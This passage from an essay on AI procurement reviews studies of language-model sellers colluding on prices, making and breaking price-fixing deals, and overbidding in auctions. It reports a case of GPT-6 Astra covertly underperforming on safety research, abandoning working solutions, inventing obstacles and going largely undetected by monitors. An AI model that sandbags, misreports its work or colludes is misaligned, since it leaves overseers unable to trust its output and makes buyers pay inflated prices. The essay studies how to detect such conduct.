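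Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, and with one version of the instructions profits came close to those of a monopoly. The effect depended on small differences in wording. Prices were lower when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually means selling more. The models' notes suggested that they were avoiding a price war. To test this, the researchers returned to earlier rounds and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The model then set higher prices. In February 2026 they repeated the main experiment with GPT-5.2, which charged 1.79 on average, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

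Fish and colleagues also tested auctions, which are closer to a government purchase. Two GPT-4 bidders repeatedly competed for an item that was worth the same to both. Each bidder kept an average of 11.5% of the item's value as profit when the instructions stressed that lower bids increase profit, and 0.6% when they stressed that higher bids win more often. In a government contract, where the lowest offer wins, the behaviour that produced the larger profit would mean offers well above cost. An AI company that used its own model to prepare bids might therefore overcharge a ministry without anyone intending it. Asking the model would not reveal the problem, because when the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, it answered that it would not.

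Both sellers in these experiments always used the same model. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested whether the effect survives when sellers use different models. It put cheap models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek into a market with four sellers and ran each of 11 combinations of models 20 times, for 200 rounds each time. If all four sellers charged the monopoly price of 2.05, each earned 0.20 a round. A seller that cut its price to 1.50 would earn 0.34 and leave the others with 0.08, so every seller had a strong incentive to undercut.

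When all four sellers used Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. The figure was 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. GPT sellers captured none of it, but only because they raised their prices so far that they lost customers. On average, markets that mixed models were not significantly less collusive than single-model markets. Which models were in the mix mattered more. Gemini started with high prices and made mixed markets more collusive, while Claude followed its rivals' price cuts and made them less collusive. Only markets with one model from each developer were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

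Lee also describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of models from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Telling the models not to collude did not help, but outside enforcement did. So a ministry can't assume that two models will compete just because their developers do. But the experiment used small or older models, and more capable ones may behave differently.

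Other features of the market can make more difference than who built the models. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied several of them using models from one developer, DeepSeek:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two that aim for long-run profit | 22% |
| Three | 36% |
| Four | 11% |
| Five | 3% |
| Two, one of which cares only about immediate profit | 10% |
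| Two, one of which sees less of its rival's past prices | 7% |
| Two, one using a larger model than the other | 21% |

Adding a third seller delayed collusion but otherwise did not help, and prices came close to the competitive level only with five sellers. Few governments could find five frontier developers to bid for a contract. Hiding price data from one seller was almost as effective and much easier.

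*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied markets where the cheapest seller gets all the business. Models that set a new price every round, given their rivals' full price history, could keep prices high. Models that were given only a summary of their own profits, and changed their pricing plan only every 25 or 50 rounds, moved towards the competitive price. The researchers changed several things at once, so it is not clear which mattered most. A ministry could apply the same idea by taking sealed bids a few times a year and not telling the losers what the winner charged. It might not be able to keep those prices secret for long, because many governments have to publish what they pay.

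Models that can communicate sometimes make explicit deals, but these may not last. The testing company Andon Labs runs simulations in which AI models manage competing vending machines. In one, described in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email each other under false names. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. In an earlier contest between Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 tried to start a price-fixing agreement, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

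The experiments give some support to each side of the debate about superintelligence. Models from different developers can end up acting in each other's interest without sharing an aim, communicating or seeing each other's code, which makes Yudkowsky's prediction more plausible. But collusion weakened when there were five sellers and when one seller had less information, as Drexler would expect, and GPT-5.6 Sol broke its deal at the first opportunity. The experiments are much weaker evidence about a plot against a buyer, because the models were seeking profit for the businesses they worked for, as instructed, and high prices benefit every seller's owner. A misaligned system would have to act against its own operators and find a partner willing to do the same.

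### Using one supplier's results to judge another's

A buyer with two suppliers can compare their work, even if it can't tell how well either supplier could do. Economists call this yardstick competition. It is especially useful against a system that quietly does worse than it can, because a poor result on its own looks the same whether the task was too hard or the system held back.

OpenAI's November 2026 report *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* describes a real case involving GPT-6 Astra, which staff had seen abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the capability version. It did not disclose that it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect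 this. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. For many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right.

OpenAI could make this comparison because it suspected that the description mattered. A ministry may have no such suspicion, but a rival's results could alert it. Suppose it gives two models the same safety work, and knows from other jobs that the main model is usually slightly better. At full effort the main model would complete 16% of the items and the rival 15%. A model that holds back loses the same proportion of its score as GPT-6 Astra did:

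| Which model holds back | Main model's score | Rival's score | How the result looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16% | 15% | Normal |
| Only the main model | 10% | 15% | Main model unexpectedly behind |
| Only the rival | 16% | 9% | Rival unexpectedly far behind |
| Both | 10% | 9% | Normal |

If both models hold back, the main model still does slightly better than the other, as usual, and the ministry concludes that the work is hard. This could happen without the models conspiring. Two developers may train their models to have similar ethical doubts, and the models may then hold back on the same work, just as models with correlated errors give the same wrong answers.

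The ministry therefore needs a standard of comparison that does not come from either model. It could have human experts do a sample of the tasks, or run an older model that it has tested before. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, showed essentially no difference between the two versions of the work. If an older and generally weaker model does better than both new ones on one kind of task, the ministry has good reason to investigate. It can also repeat OpenAI's test by describing the same task in different ways. This would reveal the problem even if both models held back, as long as they did so because of the description.

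These comparisons need a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 16%, the ministry would need about 500 graded items from each model, and more if many of the items came from the same few tasks. A gap that size would not prove that the lower-scoring model was holding back, since its rival might be better at that kind of work. Engineers would have to read the model's attempts and look for working solutions that it abandoned.

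The ministry should also be careful about how it responds to open refusals. If it takes work away from a supplier whenever a model refuses, the supplier has a reason to train the model not to refuse, and a model that still has doubts may then do the work badly without saying so.
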